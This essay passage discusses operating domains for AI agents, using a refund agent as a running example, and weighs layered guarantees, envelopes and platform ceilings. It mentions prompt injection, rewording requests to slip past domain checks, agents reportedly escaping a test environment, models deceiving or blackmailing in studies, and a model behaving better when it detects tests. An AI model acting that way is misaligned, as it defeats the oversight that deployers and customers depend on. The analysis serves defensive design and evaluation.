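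Customers also have a reason to try to talk the agent out of its instructions. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites tests in which GPT-4, now an old model, followed an attacker's planted instructions about 24% of the time, and nearly twice as often under a stronger attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left the company's test environment and got into another company's systems. An operating domain therefore protects people only to the extent that something other than the agent can enforce it.

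Giving a general-purpose AI system an operating domain is easier when the system has few tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents from domain-specific ones, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools those tasks need. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) describes turning a general model into a "Job Performer" by limiting its context and tools and checking its actions. In both cases, the underlying model can stay general while the company restricts the agent built around it.

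Requiring human approval does little to limit an agent if reviewers barely check its proposals. If a manager has to approve every refund above €50 and accepts 200 in a row within two seconds each, the agent is in effect issuing them alone. Hsu and colleagues would therefore use approval records to classify an agent, and would treat it as more autonomous than it is configured to be if reviewers never edit or reject anything. They also suggest occasionally inserting a wrong but harmless proposal, which the system intercepts before it takes effect, to measure how often reviewers notice.

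None of these limits controls what the agent tells people. The agent could promise a customer €500 that the payment tool won't release, or advise them to plug in a kettle that arrived cracked. The shop can restrict payments with a few lines of code, but to keep the conversation safe it has to rely on the model or on another fallible program that checks the text.

### Guarantees that end with the domain

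*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. In its example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water to anyone who needs it, and avoid disturbing residents who are resting. Three layers check the robot's plan. The last column of the table applies the same scheme to the refund agent.

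| Layer | When it checks | In the care home | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before observing the surroundings | Rejects a plan to enter rooms during rest hours | Rejects a request from someone who isn't logged in |
| Operational | After observing them, before acting | Blocks Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way | Checks that nobody has already refunded the order |
| Functional | During the action | Stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor | Stops if the payment system reports an error |

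The operational layer contains the operational design domain (ODD), which has five dimensions: the physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, the context (such as the time of day), who has authorised what, and social rules such as privacy. A car's ODD doesn't include the last two. For example, a robot may be able to drive down a hospital corridor at an hour when the hospital doesn't allow it.

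Each layer's guarantee depends on the one before. The functional layer guarantees that the robot won't hit anyone as long as it is inside its ODD and below a set speed. Outside the ODD, the guarantee no longer holds, even if every part of the robot works. The robot then has to drop part of its plan, hand over to a person or reach a minimal risk condition. In the shop, the guarantee that nobody gets the same refund twice holds only if the order records are current. If they are an hour out of date, the payment tool can work correctly and still pay a refund twice.

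The chance that all three guarantees hold is

p(user) × p(operational, if user holds) × p(functional, if both hold)

With the paper's illustrative figures, this is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 86%, so roughly one run in seven would break at least one guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues based these figures loosely on studies of other systems and didn't test a robot. The figures are also inconsistent, because a second formula that should give the same probability gives 83% with the paper's inputs. A third formula, which the paper presents as a lower bound, gives slightly more than 83% because it ignores the chance that all three layers fail at once. Using it as a lower bound could overstate how safe the robot is.

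The argument about timing is more convincing than the numbers, because no program can tell from the wording of the caregiver's request that Room 15 is closed. The problem with the numbers is that layers don't fail independently if they all use the same language model. The paper also acknowledges that nobody yet has a good way to estimate these probabilities for agents, whose plans can differ each time they receive the same instruction.

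### An envelope that includes the software

In *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Sabir, Zheng and colleagues (2026) review agents that combine language with images, maps or sensor data to help run transport. They recommend an "operational envelope" for uses other than driving, since "ODD" already has a fixed meaning in driving. The envelope specifies the area and road network, traffic and weather, how fresh the data must be, permitted actions, human supervision, fallback resources, excluded cases, and the versions of the model and its tools.

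The review proposes letting the language model interpret and coordinate, while specialised programs that engineers can check handle forecasting, optimisation and direct control. One system in the review, Virtual Traffic Police, works this way in simulation. When an unforeseen incident occurs, the language model adjusts the settings of specialised traffic controllers, which continue to run the signals.

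The review covers 42 systems or families of closely related systems. Researchers had tested 21 of them only on fixed data, 20 in simulators, one under controlled conditions in the real world, and none in sustained use. None came with substantial evidence about how it fails. The review gives good reason to be cautious, but it can't show that an operational envelope prevents accidents. To test this, Sabir and colleagues propose comparing the specialised system alone, the language model alone, the two together, and the two together with safeguards such as an independent monitor.

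The refund agent's table is missing a row for the model version. If the provider replaces the model, the shop's test results apply to a system it no longer uses. Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, a new model version that could change tested behaviour suspends the claim of reliability until the company has retested the agent.

Testing each new version can take a long time. By the rule of three, the shop needs 3,000 claims without a serious error to confirm that the rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000. If it receives 200 claims a day and staff check the new version's decisions before anyone acts on them, the test takes 15 days. With a new version every month, the shop would spend half its time testing.

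The deployer can save time by replaying old claims to test a new model, which may take only hours, and by keeping the tested version for as long as the provider offers it. The payment tool's limits also stay in force whichever model is running. But replayed claims are a poor test of conversation, because the records don't contain customers' answers to questions the old model never asked.

Naming the model isn't enough either. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent with read-only access in a sealed-off test environment poses a different risk from the same product with access to live systems. A company that tests its agent in one setup and runs it in another could therefore draw the wrong conclusions from its tests, even if the model hasn't changed. To prevent this, Hsu and colleagues make their claims about a whole deployment, including the surrounding software, tools and access rights.

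### Requests don't come in millimetres

An engineer can test a car in rain of 7 millimetres per hour, but there is no agreed scale for requests in words, so it is hard to say whether a new request lies between two that the agent has handled well. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example from 2025, in which a maths question about picking kiwis mentioned that five of them were "a bit smaller than average". The size made no difference to the answer, but all the models that Apple's researchers tested did substantially worse on questions with irrelevant details of this kind. Such details may affect newer models less, but someone writing an ODD would probably not have thought to exclude them.

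Bensalem and colleagues face the same problem. They want an agent's guarantees to weaken gradually as the agent moves away from its tested conditions, which requires measuring how far it has moved. This is straightforward for speeds and times, but they acknowledge that no suitable measure exists for the meaning of a plan.

The best reply is to define the domain by things that do have a scale. For example, the refund tool receives an order number and an amount, however the customer phrased the complaint. Scales that rate what a task demands, such as ADeLe's, may eventually describe the wording as well. Until then, this approach works for agents that act through a few well-defined tools, but hardly at all for a chatbot that only produces text. Even the refund agent still has to interpret what the customer wrote, such as whether "it came in two pieces" means a broken vase or a delivery in two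 boxes.

### Users who choose the task

Robotaxi passengers can only make requests about their trip, but the refund agent's customers can type anything. The agent therefore has to recognise requests outside its domain. Bensalem and colleagues cite research in which leading language models failed to detect about 12% of such requests, and about 71% when the requests were reworded to get past the model. At these rates, if the shop received 500 out-of-domain requests a month, the agent would mistakenly accept about 60 of them, or about 350 if all of them were reworded this way.

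How much harm an agent can do when it fails to recognise an out-of-domain request depends on its tools. If the refund agent mistakenly writes a poem for a customer, it does little harm. If it had email and a web browser, a disguised request could do far more damage. The shop can limit this damage by restricting the agent's tools, even though it can't control what customers ask for. This is much less useful to a company selling a general assistant, because its customers expect the assistant to read their email and spend their money.

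### When generality is the product

People buy general assistants partly for uses that nobody listed in advance. Assessing each use separately would remove much of that value, and companies may have too many uses to assess anyway. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform, and that a platform at the payments company Stripe connects one agent service to more than 1,000 skills and tools. Even 1,000 tools form 499,500 possible pairs, and there are many more combinations of three or more.

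Hsu and colleagues accept that a single description of such a platform would be "too broad to bind anything" and suggest a ceiling instead. The platform's owner would guarantee that no agent built on it can exceed a stated level of autonomy, use a tool outside an approved register or reach data it has no right to. One counterexample would disprove the guarantee, so testers would know what to look for. Employees could still invent new uses below the ceiling, and the company could reserve detailed assessments for agents that move money or contact customers.

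Such a ceiling limits damage but doesn't show that any agent does its job well, as the draft acknowledges. An agent that only reads documents and writes summaries would stay below almost any ceiling, but a manager could still make a disastrous decision based on a wrong summary. A flaw in the ceiling would also affect every agent on the platform at once.

An operating domain can start narrow and widen as evidence accumulates, as in Utah's approach to prescriptions. This preserves more of the system's generality, provided that the evidence covers each new use.

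### Agents that change their own conditions

The refund agent's decisions can change the claims it receives. If customers discover that it approves every report of a broken parcel worth less than €50, they will report more broken parcels. Suppose that 2% of claims were false when the shop tested the agent, and that it pays all of them. If that share rises to 10% as more customers find out, the error rate also rises to 10%, even though the agent treats each claim as it did before. The shop could accept an error rate of only 8% for a €50 refund.

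An agent can also write a note about a customer and later read it as fact, so one mistaken entry could affect every later claim by that customer.

The shop can watch for both by comparing current claims with those in the test and having staff check a random sample of payments and notes. The €2,000 daily limit keeps losses down in the meantime, but it would also delay honest customers once dishonest ones had used it up.

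A harder problem arises if a model can recognise tests and behaves differently in them. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of real cases and undetected tests, but never in the 90% of tests it detects. In 3,000 tests, the shop would find about 3 violations instead of 30, and would estimate the violation rate at 0.1% instead of 1%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the shop more confident in the wrong estimate.

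Hsu and colleagues list this among their open questions. Testers can make it harder for the agent to recognize a test by using real claims, or by running a new version alongside staff without carrying out its decisions. They can also compare the rate of violations in tests with the rate in audited use, where a large gap would be a warning that the agent behaves differently when tested. Both methods could miss a rare violation that the agent saves for an unusual opportunity. This is another reason to put the spending limit in the payment tool, which applies the same rule whether or not the agent believes it is being tested.

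### Confine, specialise, predict or trust

Khlaaf, like Hsu and colleagues, would confine general models to defined applications. This gives outsiders something definite to check and suits the refund agent well. But it rules out uses nobody has assessed, and someone has to pay for each assessment and repeat it when the software changes.

In *Chatbots are a waste of AI's real potential* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the industry should focus less on "one-size-fits-all tools" and build narrow ones for particular problems, which he says are often more effective. In a New York Times passage quoted in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* (2025), he adds that systems such as Waymo's driving system and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won't deceive or blackmail people as language models have done in some studies, because "their operating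 parameters are much narrower".

This is a good argument about that kind of misbehaviour, since a program that can only output the shape of a protein can't threaten anybody. But narrow systems still fail at the tasks they were built for. Waymo's cars, for example, have illegally passed school buses. Specialised systems are also less flexible. A refund program that offers customers a menu of five complaints is easy to test, but it can't help someone whose problem isn't on the menu.

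The claim that narrow tools are more effective may also become harder to defend if general models keep improving. The AI researcher Rich Sutton wrote in 2019 that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His claim is about methods, and engineers can use a general learning method to train a system for one narrow job, although people often cite the quote against specialised systems. In Sabir and colleagues' division of labour, a general model calls on specialised programs, so developers don't have to choose between the two.

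A third option is to use Zhou and colleagues' assessors to predict success case by case instead of setting a boundary in advance. An operator could then accept an unusual request that a fixed list would have excluded. However, customers and regulators would no longer have a boundary they could read, and the operator would depend on forecasts that are still too weak for most high-stakes work. The forecasts are weakest on unfamiliar tasks, which is where operators of a general-purpose system most need them.

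The remaining position is to rely on broad competence and alignment. Developers train a model to pursue goals and values that people endorse, and trust it to handle whatever comes up. This helps because no list can cover every situation. For example, a customer might mention that a heater from the shop gives them headaches. A capable agent could recognise possible carbon monoxide poisoning and tell them to get out of the house, while one that kept strictly to its domain might treat the message as a complaint about a damaged parcel and offer a refund.

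Khlaaf objects that alignment only specifies what a system should do, whereas safety concerns the harm it may cause even when it does as intended. In her example, a self-driving car could get into the correct lane for every turn and still force other drivers to brake hard, so engineers need a separate rule against that. Developers could reasonably define alignment to include consideration for other drivers, but someone would still have to find out how often the car forces them to brake.

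Marcus doubts that current methods can deliver even the intended behaviour, telling Communications of the ACM that you can't give language models an instruction and expect them to follow it reliably. That is too pessimistic for many everyday tasks, where models follow instructions well enough to be useful. But a model must never exceed a payment limit, and a company that relied on alignment alone to enforce one would be giving up a check that takes almost no effort to write.

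The shop can combine these positions. It can enforce the spending limit in software, use an assessor to send doubtful claims to staff, and still want a model with enough sense to recognise the danger from the heater. A general assistant with access to someone's bank account, email and calendar is a much harder case. Its owner could cap payments in the same way, but couldn't cap the damage from a badly judged email.
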